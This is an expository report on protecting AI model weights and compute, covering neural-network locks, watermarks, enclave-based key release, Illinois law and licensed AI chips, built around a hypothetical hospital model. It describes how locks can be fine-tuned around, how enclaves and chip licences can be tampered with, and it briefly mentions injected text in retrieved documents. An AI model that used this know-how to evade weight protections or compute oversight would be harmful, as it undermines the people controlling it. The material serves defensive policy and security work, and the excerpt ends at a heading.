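Wang and colleagues tested six types of network on image and text classification. A vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, scored 81.4% on CIFAR-100 with the key and 1.2% without it. BERT sorted news articles into four topics with 87.2% accuracy when it had the key and 25.3%, about the level of guessing, when it didn't. The lock also survived the update that had defeated the earlier ones. In that test, ResNet-152 scored 88.88% on CIFAR-100 with the key and 1.02% without it.

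Updating only the key generally worked as well as full fine-tuning for images, but it sometimes worked less well for text. On TweetEval, which tests how well models recognise sentiment in tweets, DeBERTa (a successor to BERT) scored 66.2% after a key-only update and 74.5% after full fine-tuning. A developer would have to weigh that loss against the effort of locking the model again after every update.

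The paper also argues mathematically that a model without its key is useless, using an upper limit on how much the model's output can vary. If each of the model's L layers loses a share α of its weights, the main part of that limit shrinks to (1 − α)ᴸ of its former size, or 36% for α = 0.05 and 20 layers. The experiments are better evidence than this argument, because a model whose outputs vary less is not necessarily useless, and the proof assumes that the weights are independent of one another, which training does not ensure.

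In the robustness test, an attacker with 20% of the training data tried to repair the locked network by fine-tuning it. The highest accuracy reached was 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100, all far below the 89% to 93% that authorised users got. For other kinds of attack, the paper relies on an analysis of one of the earlier locks. It also leaves out attackers who exploit the rule AdaLoc uses to choose the key, although it publishes that rule.

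Creating the lock requires no retraining, but the key for Llama-3-8B would take up roughly 800 megabytes. Wang and colleagues say a trusted application typically has around 10 megabytes of secure memory, though newer data-centre chips can protect far more. They did not test AdaLoc on models that write text, such as the discharge model, and they warn that the key might be less stable in those models.

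### A lock built into the accelerator

Li and colleagues designed LLA to lock models that generate text. They assume an attacker that could be a group of dishonest users, cloud providers and network operators working together. The attacker has all the published weights and a small part of the training data, and can send requests to a working copy and study the answers. The attacker can't read the key, which is stored in the AI accelerator, the chip that does the model's arithmetic.

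Language models contain a few abnormally large values, called outliers, that have a disproportionate effect on the output. The paper cites a finding that suppressing six of them in Llama-7B did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. LLA finds the neurons that trigger outliers in one block of the model and shuffles their outputs in groups of 16, so that only the right key can restore their order.

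In simplified form, the locked block computes

Y = H · R · K · (Kᵀ · Rᵀ · W)

H stands for the neurons' outputs and W for the original weights that follow them. K is the secret shuffle, and R is a rotation that mixes the values. The superscript T marks the transpose, which for these matrices undoes the original, so K · Kᵀ and R · Rᵀ both leave numbers unchanged. With the right key, the shuffle and rotation cancel out, leaving H · W, as in the unlocked model. The developer ships the part in brackets as a single block of weights, and the accelerator supplies K. If the accelerator applies a different shuffle, nothing cancels. The rotation addresses the weakness in the three-neuron example by spreading the influence of the most important neurons over many key bits.

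The locking module sits where results leave the accelerator's grid of multiplying units. It has 56 switches for each group of 16 values, and each switch either passes two values unchanged or swaps them, depending on one bit of the key. A key of 7,168 bits therefore protects 2,048 neurons. The module adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. This figure comes from counting operations, because the experiments ran on a workstation with an ordinary Nvidia card rather than on a locked accelerator.

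Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models from Nvidia's Minitron family, with 4 or 8 billion weights each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, the unmodified models scored between 54.6% and 65.2%. The right key preserves this performance because the transformations cancel out exactly. Wrong keys made all four models unusable in every configuration.

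The team then spent up to two hours on each attempt to break its own lock. The attacks returned at most 86% of the protected neurons to their original places when the lock covered 256 neurons, and at most 38% when it covered 8,192. When the team replaced the shuffle with HPNN-style sign flips, an attack recovered the entire key for one of the 4-billion-weight models. Longer keys made LLA more robust, but two hours on one graphics card is a short test for a model that may have cost millions of dollars to train. The team acknowledges that an attacker with enough computing power may be able to replace the whole locked block. It also found the lock less effective on very small models, which lack pronounced outliers.

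### Why most of these keys are not cryptographic keys

Wang and colleagues state in a footnote that their "key" is not a cryptographic key. The same is true when the "key" is a style of painting, a level of pruning or a shuffle of neurons. Someone without the right cryptographic key can learn practically nothing about the contents of an encrypted file, and a key with one wrong bit is as useless as any other wrong key.

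Someone who steals a model locked with AdaLoc can still read 95% of the weights, which contain much of what the model learned. To use the model, the thief needs only replacement weights that work well enough, not the exact key. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network, but in their own test, fine-tuning on a fraction of the training data recovered some of the model's performance.

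A nearly correct key may also work. Gao and colleagues found that guessed instructions restored 62.82% accuracy on average when the attacker had the same public image editor as the developer. When the developer used a customised editor that the attacker lacked, the figure fell to 6.46%. When the attacker had also seen ten of the edited pictures, guesses restored 68.48% with the public editor and 37.19% with the customised one.

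For the same reason, the length of a key is a poor measure of how strong the lock is. LLA's 7,168 bits count switches rather than the work an attacker must do, so the lock isn't necessarily more secure than encrypted computation, which commonly uses 128 bits. Nobody has shown that finding a workable setting for the switches is as hard as a known mathematical problem, so the evidence for the lock's security is that the attacks tried so far have failed.

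The hard locks of Clifford and colleagues are a partial exception. One version encrypts the weights with AES, a standard cipher, using a key derived from the chip's fingerprint. AES is strong, but the clock fingerprint allows only about a million possible keys. The memory fingerprint would bring the lock much closer to real encryption. Even then, the hospital has an authorised machine and may be able to copy the decrypted weights if there is no enclave.

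### Locking and watermarking

A watermark is a hidden signal in a model's weights or output that lets the owner recognise the model later. It differs from a lock mainly in timing, because it helps the owner only after the model has been stolen. In *ModelLock*'s comparison, watermarks and fingerprints can verify who owns a model but can't deactivate it. A thief can still run a watermarked model at full quality, and the owner has to find the copy and take the thief to court. The thief may be able to dispute the evidence by adding a second watermark and claiming that it was there first.

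*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys protection for models that generate images and video. It classifies locking as a way to keep unauthorised people from using a model, and watermarking as a way to hold them accountable afterwards. It lists three examples of model locking (ModelLock, FMLock and PCDiff, a lock for image generators) and twelve of model watermarking, and calls preventive protection for models "significantly underexplored".

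The two methods also need different tests. For a lock, researchers compare the model's performance with and without the key and check whether attackers can recover the key or fine-tune their way around it. For a watermark, they check whether the signal survives changes such as compressing an image or fine-tuning the model. Shi and colleagues complain that each group of researchers uses its own datasets and attacks, a problem they consider especially severe in model protection. For example, it is hard to say whether LLA is stronger than AdaLoc because the two teams tested different models on different tasks.

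A developer could use both a lock and a watermark. The lock would make a stolen discharge model less useful, and if someone broke it, the watermark would help to prove in court where the model came from. PCDiff already accounts for compatibility with watermarks.

### What a lock does about the five misuses

Locks mainly defend against a thief who has the model file but not the key or the chip. AdaLoc and LLA could be useful additions to ordinary security, because a leaked copy would be worth much less. The clock lock would not stop a thief who owns the right kind of graphics card, and a wake word no longer protects the model once an employee has passed it on.

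The locks control who can run the model, so they don't stop misuse by anyone who is allowed to run it. The hospital has the key and can still use the model to rank its patients. In the three-neuron example, the chip flips the same two signs whether the score goes to a family doctor or an insurer. The locks also don't detect a user who lies, because the hospital's software unlocks the model before the user types anything.

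*Locket* (2025) comes closer to a use restriction by locking separate features of one model. The developer keeps the model on its own server, and the model answers properly when a customer uses an authorised feature and refuses otherwise. For instance, the hospital could use it for summarising but not for programming. Passwords are a poor way to control access to features because customers can guess or share them, and *Locket* treats both as attacks that a good system must withstand. But locking features would not prevent the hospital's ranking, which needs only the summarising feature that the hospital paid for.

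A buyer who wants to retrain the model has a lawful copy and a working key, so a lock does little to stop them. Training models to resist fine-tuning addresses this problem more directly. Li and colleagues assume that nobody can run an unauthorised model on a licensed accelerator. If that is true, the buyer could not use a retrained version there. But the locking module only reorders values, so something else in the system would have to check which model is running.

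AdaLoc could make it easier for the developer to change the mission. In the tests, new values for 5% of the weights turned a network that read handwritten digits into one that recognised clothing. A developer that supplies the hospital's keys could likewise change what the discharge model does by sending a new key, or disable the model by refusing to supply one.

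## Releasing model weights only to approved machines: the Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is an open standard for keeping a model's weights encrypted until a customer's machine proves that it is running approved software. OPAQUE, a company that works on confidential computing (running programs inside secure enclaves), published it in September 2026. A model lock leaves much of a stolen model readable, whereas a thief who copies weights protected by WCM gets an ordinary encrypted file. The protection depends on who can obtain the key.

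*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE is responding to customers who want to run valuable models on infrastructure they control, including clouds that stay within one country's borders. Once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract. Most confidential computing for AI hides the customer's data from the company providing the model. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says the Weight Custody Manifest instead "protects the model from the customer."

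### One release from start to finish

The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. The developer and a custodian, who runs the service that releases the key, both sign it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explains that the conditions specify what evidence the hardware must supply and which versions of the serving software are approved. The serving software loads the weights and answers requests. The manifest identifies each version by its measurement, a short code computed from the software. Changing a single character of the software changes the measurement.

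For the hospital's discharge model, a release would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights. The developer and the custodian sign a manifest that approves one version of the discharge software, and the custodian's key service records which manifest applies. The hospital downloads the encrypted weights.
2. The hospital's server starts the software inside an enclave and asks the key service for the key. The service replies with a challenge, a fresh value that it will accept only once.
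3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a report that contains the challenge, the software's measurement and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires a graphics chip with its own protection, that chip supplies evidence too.
4. The key service checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that nobody has revoked the chip's certificate and that the challenge is the one it just issued. It also looks for the measurement on the manifest's list.
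5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model key with the temporary public key and sends it to the hospital. Only the enclave holds the private key, so only the enclave can recover the model key and decrypt the weights.

The single-use challenge stops the hospital from modifying the software and then sending an old report. The temporary key stops it from forwarding a genuine report from another machine, because only that other machine could read the reply. The hospital also can't write a more permissive manifest and sign it with its own keys, because the key service has already recorded the one it will accept.

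If the hospital's technicians add a function that saves the decrypted weights to a disk, the new measurement won't be on the list, so the service won't release the key. The service would also withhold the key after a harmless bug fix, so the developer and the custodian have to approve every update before the hospital can use it. This could delay an urgent security patch.

### Expiry and renewal

The hospital's software has to renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, which it calls a "renewable lease", because a machine's state can change after it has received the key. If the developer finds a flaw in an approved version, the custodian can refuse the next renewal.

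With hourly renewals, a compromised hospital machine would soon lose access to the model, but an internet outage of more than an hour would leave physicians writing their summaries by hand. Monthly renewals would avoid most such interruptions but could let an attacker use the model for up to a month.

Expiry also depends on software running on the customer's premises. Siddique says that whoever deploys WCM has to connect the renewal rules to the program that serves the model and give it a suitable clock. If the hospital could set that clock back, it could postpone expiry. He also cautions that a status change in OPAQUE's Python code doesn't prove that the machine has erased the key from memory.

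### What the public demonstration showed

OPAQUE's public example tests the key-release decision without a real enclave. It creates a manifest, signs it as both developer and custodian, and sends the key service two requests. In the run Siddique described for the Agentic AI Foundation, the service released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for the changed one, with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

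In the example, ordinary software generated a synthetic chip report, the key was a placeholder, and the program never loaded model weights. Both sides of the exchange ran in a single Python process. The example therefore shows that the code applies the rule correctly, but it provides no evidence that a chip can keep the weights secret or that the key is transmitted safely.

The accompanying test suite has the same limitation, because it uses made-up certificates for the processors and skips the cryptographic checks on graphics chips. All 91 cases passed, including tests of signatures, key release, custody while the model runs and the tracking of models derived from other models.

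Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence than the public example, but the public can't repeat the test by running the quickstart on a laptop. A developer would still have to test the machine it planned to deploy the model on.

Neither Siddique nor Pogorelec names anyone besides OPAQUE who has implemented the standard. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which shows that the build process is repeatable, not that a second team has written its own version. The specification is still a developer preview, and Siddique writes that "an open format needs independent implementations".

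In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced a separate standard, TRACE, for verifying AI systems while they run. AMD, Intel and the research institute TII have worked with OPAQUE on TRACE, but this doesn't mean they have adopted WCM.

### Confidential computing already in service

Large cloud companies already sell the technology that WCM depends on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, cites Azure Confidential VMs and Google Cloud Confidential Computing as examples. Releasing secrets after attestation isn't new either. In slides for the Confidential Computing Summit, Microsoft's Russinovich (2026) shows a service that checks a machine's evidence and then releases secrets according to a policy, with Microsoft's payment service as an example. WCM's main addition is a common file format in which a developer and a custodian can state the conditions for a particular set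 of weights.

Commercial AI services mostly use enclaves to protect customers. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from itself and from cloud providers. If the hospital used such a service, the enclave would protect its patients' records. WCM instead uses an enclave to protect the model's weights on a machine that the hospital runs. One enclave can protect both the records and the weights, as long as each side accepts the software inside it.

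Unlike encrypted inference, enclaves are fast enough for everyday use, because the chip decrypts the data before computing on it. The survey reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

Until recently, large models were harder to protect because they need several graphics chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published in April, still listed the lack of multi-chip support as the central limitation. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remove that limitation for linked chips in one system. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware protects the weights in the processor, in the graphics chips' memory and on the links between them. The graphics chips release the keys for their protected session only after the attestation checks succeed.

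The idea of leasing a model inside an enclave is older than WCM. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration in which a "custodian" lets a "borrower" run a powerful model without trusting the borrower with the weights. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes three requirements: the borrower must not be able to read the weights, the custodian must receive reliable reports of how much computing took place, and the custodian must be able to shut the model down with an off-switch that the borrower can't remove.

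The two organisations packaged the model in an enclave on an Intel processor, using Mithril's open-source software, and published the code. They imagined the United States leasing advanced models to its allies in this way. They said the system wasn't ready for deployment because ordinary processors were too slow and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Faster chips have since solved most of the speed problem, but the hardware attacks remain a concern.

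### What the developer has to trust

WCM reduces how much the developer has to trust the hospital's administrators, but it requires the developer to trust the chip maker, the key service and the approved software. The chip maker designs the enclave and vouches for the keys that sign attestation reports. If it makes a mistake, or if someone obtains a signing key, a false report can pass every check. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorised or had been extracted from the hardware by an attacker.

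In 2025, academic teams with physical access to servers defeated Intel's and AMD's enclave protections and extracted secrets, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to resist such attacks. OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem and refers readers to the research.

The chip makers' reply is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked doors keep customers away from the machines. It is less reassuring for WCM, which is meant to protect weights on infrastructure the customer controls. Microsoft recommends physical controls for threats that measurements can't detect, but in the example the hospital would run those controls, and the hospital is one of the parties the developer wants to guard against. The developer could put the machine in a third company's data centre, but it would then have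 to trust that company, and the hospital would give up some of the control it wanted.

Enclaves can also leak information without anyone opening the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an industry group's warning that attackers may infer secrets from a chip's power use or the time its operations take. The same group notes that some of the cryptography is fixed in the hardware. If someone broke one of those methods, the owner might have to replace the chip rather than just update its software.

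The key service is an obvious target because it holds or controls the key to the weights. *EnclaveX* (2026), a research design for protecting AI programs, has an equivalent service that manages policies, handles attestation and hands out secrets, and calls it the root of trust for the entire system. Someone who took control of such a service could approve a malicious program or release the key directly. The hospital also can't run the key service without outside supervision, because it could then give itself the key.

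The approved software may have flaws. An approved measurement shows which software started, but Siddique warns that it doesn't show the software is safe. If the developer approves a program with a function that exports the weights, the function will still work inside the enclave. An attacker might also exploit a bug after the program starts, and the measurement could stay the same.

A reviewer therefore has to examine every way data can leave the program. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists restricted input and output channels among the main elements of confidential computing for AI. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full software that serves its models so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data. Publication would also help the hospital, which would otherwise have to trust its patients' records to a program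 it can't inspect.

### Checking purposes inside the approved program

An approved program can also restrict how the model is used. The developer could write the discharge software so that it accepts only a patient number from a signed-in member of the clinical staff. The software would fetch the record, add a fixed instruction to write a discharge summary and refuse any other request. If the hospital removed these checks, the software's measurement would change and the hospital would lose access to the key. The checks would therefore be much harder to remove than a filter on an open-weight model, which anyone with a copy can delete.

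For AI systems that take actions, Microsoft recommends a "mediator", an ordinary program outside the model that enforces fixed rules. It allows only listed actions, limits their details and frequency, and releases passwords or other credentials only after approving an action. In the hospital, a mediator could allow one summary per discharge, which would stop an employee from running the whole patient database through the model to produce a ranking. But Microsoft acknowledges that a permitted action can still be unsafe, and recommends separate approval for actions with serious or irreversible consequences.

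The developer also has to make sure the measurement covers the right files. If the fixed instruction were in a settings file outside the measured software, the hospital could replace it with an instruction to rank patients. Microsoft recommends checking the origin of such components separately, along with the weights and any documents the model searches. Even a signed document from a trusted source can contain text that changes how the model behaves.

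None of these checks controls what happens to a summary after it leaves the enclave, so the clerk with the spreadsheet can still rank patients for the insurer. The developer could remove the line about future care from the letters, but family doctors would lose useful information, and the clerk could still make a rough ranking from the diagnoses. The developer could also require the family doctor's computer to prove what software it is running before it receives a letter, but a person still has to read the letter and can copy what it says.

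### The five misuses

WCM is most useful against theft of the weights. A copy of the encrypted file cannot be used elsewhere unless the thief also gets the key, exports the weights from the approved software or defeats the enclave. Someone who breaks into the hospital's network might still send requests to the running model, but would lose access once the hospital fixed the vulnerability.

This scheme also gives the developer considerable control over retraining. The serving software doesn't need a training function, and a buyer who added one would change the software's measurement. A buyer could still train a copy on the model's answers, though the developer could slow this by limiting the number of requests.

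WCM alone doesn't stop the hospital from ranking patients, because the manifest lists approved software rather than approved reasons for using it. The checks described above could block a direct request for a ranking, but they wouldn't stop the hospital from making one out of ordinary summaries. Users can also lie about their purpose. The software can confirm that a physician is on the staff and that the patient is in the hospital, but a physician who wants the summary for a journalist passes the same checks.

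Requiring both the developer and an independent custodian to sign every new manifest could prevent the developer from changing the hospital's approved software by itself. This protection disappears if the developer also runs the key service, since it can then sign for both. In either case, the developer can offer the original weights to someone else.

### Illinois's duty to protect weights

Illinois has made protecting some model weights part of a legal duty. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois is the third state to adopt a comprehensive law of this kind, after California and New York. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, identifies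 mandatory independent audits as one of the act's distinctive additions.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, a developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer's cybersecurity practices protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. An independent auditor must check compliance every year.

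The act doesn't require encryption, enclaves or any other particular technology, but a developer that included WCM in its framework would have to implement it, because the act binds developers to their own frameworks. But WCM mainly protects weights that a developer has sent to customers, while this clause covers weights it hasn't released. A developer could use the same kind of key release on its own servers to make theft by employees harder.

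Lisa Nee, a lawyer who works in health care, writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that from January 2027 the law requires covered developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The clause on weights is narrower than the duty she describes, because it covers only unreleased weights and belongs to the framework duty that begins in 2028.

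Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. One part of the definition covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and theft or modification of them, but only if it results in death or bodily injury.

The act also requires a form of declared mission. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but it doesn't have to build those restrictions into the software.

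## AI chips that need a licence to run

An AI chip with a built-in licence check stops working when its licence expires, whatever model it is running. The Weight Custody Manifest ties one encrypted set of weights to approved machines, so it has no effect on unencrypted models. A chip licence would also cover models that the chip's owner stole or trained in secret.

Most proposals for such chips come from people who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on computing power that would block training runs above a certain size. The controls include licences that expire, caps on computation and chips that encrypt the weights they produce. The same chips could also help enforce a much narrower, mission-defined restriction, such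 as limiting a hospital's AI system to writing discharge letters.

### One licence cycle

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a large AI chip.

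At the hospital, one cycle would go like this:

1. The hospital sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips. It can do this by email if the chips have no internet connection. The application form could also ask where the chips are and what they are for.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a licence for each chip and signs it with its private key.
3. The hospital loads the licence. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is plausible, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
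4. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a counter, which goes down as the chip works.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds a valid one, it carries on. Otherwise it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The permanent record stops the hospital from using one licence twice. A chip without suitable memory for the record can instead put a fresh random number in each request and accept only a licence that contains that number.

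The hospital could load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions, but an owner could also hoard them in case the regulator stops issuing more. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licences. In a power cut, the hospital would lose whatever was left of its current licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions a form of expiry in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity.

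### What the hospital's allowance would buy

A language model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight and each token. If the discharge model has 10 billion weights, the sum is:

- 2 × 10¹⁰ operations for one token
- 2 × 10¹³ for a summary of 1,000 tokens
- 2 × 10¹⁹ for a million summaries, which is many years of discharges for most hospitals

This leaves out the work of reading the patients' records. At 4,000 tokens per record, reading would bring the total to 10²⁰.

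A regulator that allows 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for a million summaries also allows a million insurance rankings of the same length. The chip multiplies the same weights for both tasks, and the counter falls by the same amount. The counter can therefore limit how much the hospital uses the model, but it can't restrict that use to a particular mission.

The allowance would also cover retraining. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning the model on 10,000 sample letters of 1,000 tokens each would take 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 3% of the allowance.

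Petrie's licences would ration use even less precisely, because they count clock cycles rather than operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a one-week licence could cover around 30 million summaries. Petrie chose clock cycles because the goal was to switch chips on or off, not to control their use in detail.

Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on its chips in 2021. Petrie notes that licensing is probably simpler, because a licence check doesn't have to distinguish between workloads. A chip can detect mining because mining repeats one characteristic calculation, but no such pattern separates a summary for a family doctor from a summary for an insurer.

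### Computation caps and FlexHEG

Counting operations is more useful when the danger comes from the size of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²². The hospital's million summaries use one five-hundredth as many operations as the lower threshold.

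A developer could evade a cap on each chip by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a proposed way to track the total computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world, has access to all data and instructions that pass between them, and can encrypt and sign the output. It could also enforce rules about what the chip does.

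Each guarantee processor could attach a signed receipt to its results, recording how much computation went into them. The next processor would add its own share. If one group of chips performed 4 × 10²¹ operations training a model and another group performed 7 × 10²¹ continuing the training, the final receipt would show 1.1 × 10²². The run would need approval under the proposed agreement, although neither group crossed the threshold alone. This works only if every chip involved issues receipts, and Al Ramiah and colleagues still count task splitting among the risks.

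They also consider limiting how many chips can work together, or how fast data can travel between them. But researchers at Google DeepMind have trained large models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed, so limiting data speed is becoming less effective.

### Weights that need a key to leave

A chip could also encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer could train and test the model on approved chips, but any weights that left those chips would be unreadable until an oversight body released the key. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this model locking. Unlike most of the model locks described earlier, it would use real encryption.

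In the hospital's case, the developer would have to show the oversight body the discharge model and its mission before shipping the model. The body might be a national regulator or a group of safety evaluators, and the design could require several parties to release the key together. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that nothing would stop the developer from misusing the model on its own approved chips.

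Their 2025 estimates suggest that the controls that are easiest to introduce are also easier to defeat:

| Control | Resistance to tampering | Research still needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences in firmware | Low | Up to a year | Forged licences, circumvention |
| Limits on connecting chips | Medium | Less than a year | Training spread over separate groups of chips |
| Caps enforced by FlexHEG | High | Several years | Task splitting |
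| Encrypted weights | High, with secure hardware | One to five years | Misuse by the original developer |

These are judgements about designs rather than test results. Petrie's firmware paper reports no trial on a chip, and Al Ramiah and colleagues described FlexHEG as "not yet deployable". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes versions of FlexHEG that use new chips, retrofitted chips, or changes to firmware or software.

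The nearest commercial precedent is Intel's On Demand service, which activates extra features on Xeon processors after Intel has sold them. The nearest working demonstration is an enclave with an off-switch, which the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security built in 2023. The switch controlled only one program, so the processor's owner could still run anything else on it.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

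Checking where a chip is takes much less new technology. In one method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner, so a quick reply can show that the chip is near the server. A late reply may mean only that the network is slow. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and answers from a different machine.

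Nvidia already has software that could indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 that customers use to monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, though they put nothing in writing.

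The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. The package also contains the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

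The act is about smuggling and doesn't introduce chip licences. The version in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the bill's sponsor offered in June, gives the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips for data centres. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. Timed location signals would qualify, but so would periodic audits or regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for.

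The June text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, any physical change to the chip for location checks, or a mechanism that disables the chip outside a permitted area. Its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States. But it orders studies of stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, which the Secretary could later require on exported chips.

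Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be a surprise, which gives a smuggler time to hide the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an audit the owner can anticipate is much weaker evidence than a location signal sent at a random time.

### Tampering

An owner has physical access to the chip and can attack it for as long as they like. They might disturb its power supply so that it skips the licence check, or interfere with the wires that feed the counter. Petrie accepts that firmware licences are vulnerable to physical attacks, but argues that these would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

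*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that replaces the single check with thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data left or right. Whenever the chip powers up, each block starts with an allowance of zero, generates a random number and waits for a matching licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The main version stores only public keys, so an attacker has no secret to extract.

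One of the experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that the security community had managed to break every hardware security module (a component that protects keys and other secrets) it had got hold of. The paper suggests putting the checks on separate hardware, partly because tighter security on the AI chip itself can delay production or require changes to the chip. Petrie's many blocks might make an attack too laborious to repeat, but nobody has tested this by attacking the design in a physical chip.

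Even if Petrie is right, the defence depends on scale. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which matters for training the largest models, but someone who has stolen the discharge model needs to unlock only one chip.

### Chips already in use

A thief could also avoid the licence check by using an older chip without one. Petrie proposes updating the firmware on chips that have already been sold. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features, and a government could order owners to install the new firmware or make it a condition of buying more chips. A version counter that only goes up would then stop owners from reinstalling the old firmware.

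This would probably work for large cloud companies, which need a steady supply of new chips. It would work less well for an owner who plans to break the rules and already has enough chips. Chips without the update would become unimportant for the largest training runs as newer chips overtook them, but they could run a 10-billion-weight model for years.

### Who holds the signing key

Whoever signs the licences can shut down every chip that depends on them. If a regulator refused the hospital a licence over the insurance rankings, it would also stop any other work the hospital might be using those chips for, such as reading X-rays. A government could use the same power against a newspaper or a foreign rival.

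Petrie proposes requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. With three regulators and a two-thirds rule, it would take two of them to disable the hospital's chips or approve a smuggler's. Requiring all three signatures would make it harder to approve a smuggler's chips but would let any one regulator disable the hospital's. Petrie also advises against letting chip makers decide, because they might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity.

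A thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Each backup could also be stolen, so it needs the same protection as the original.

### Foreign customers

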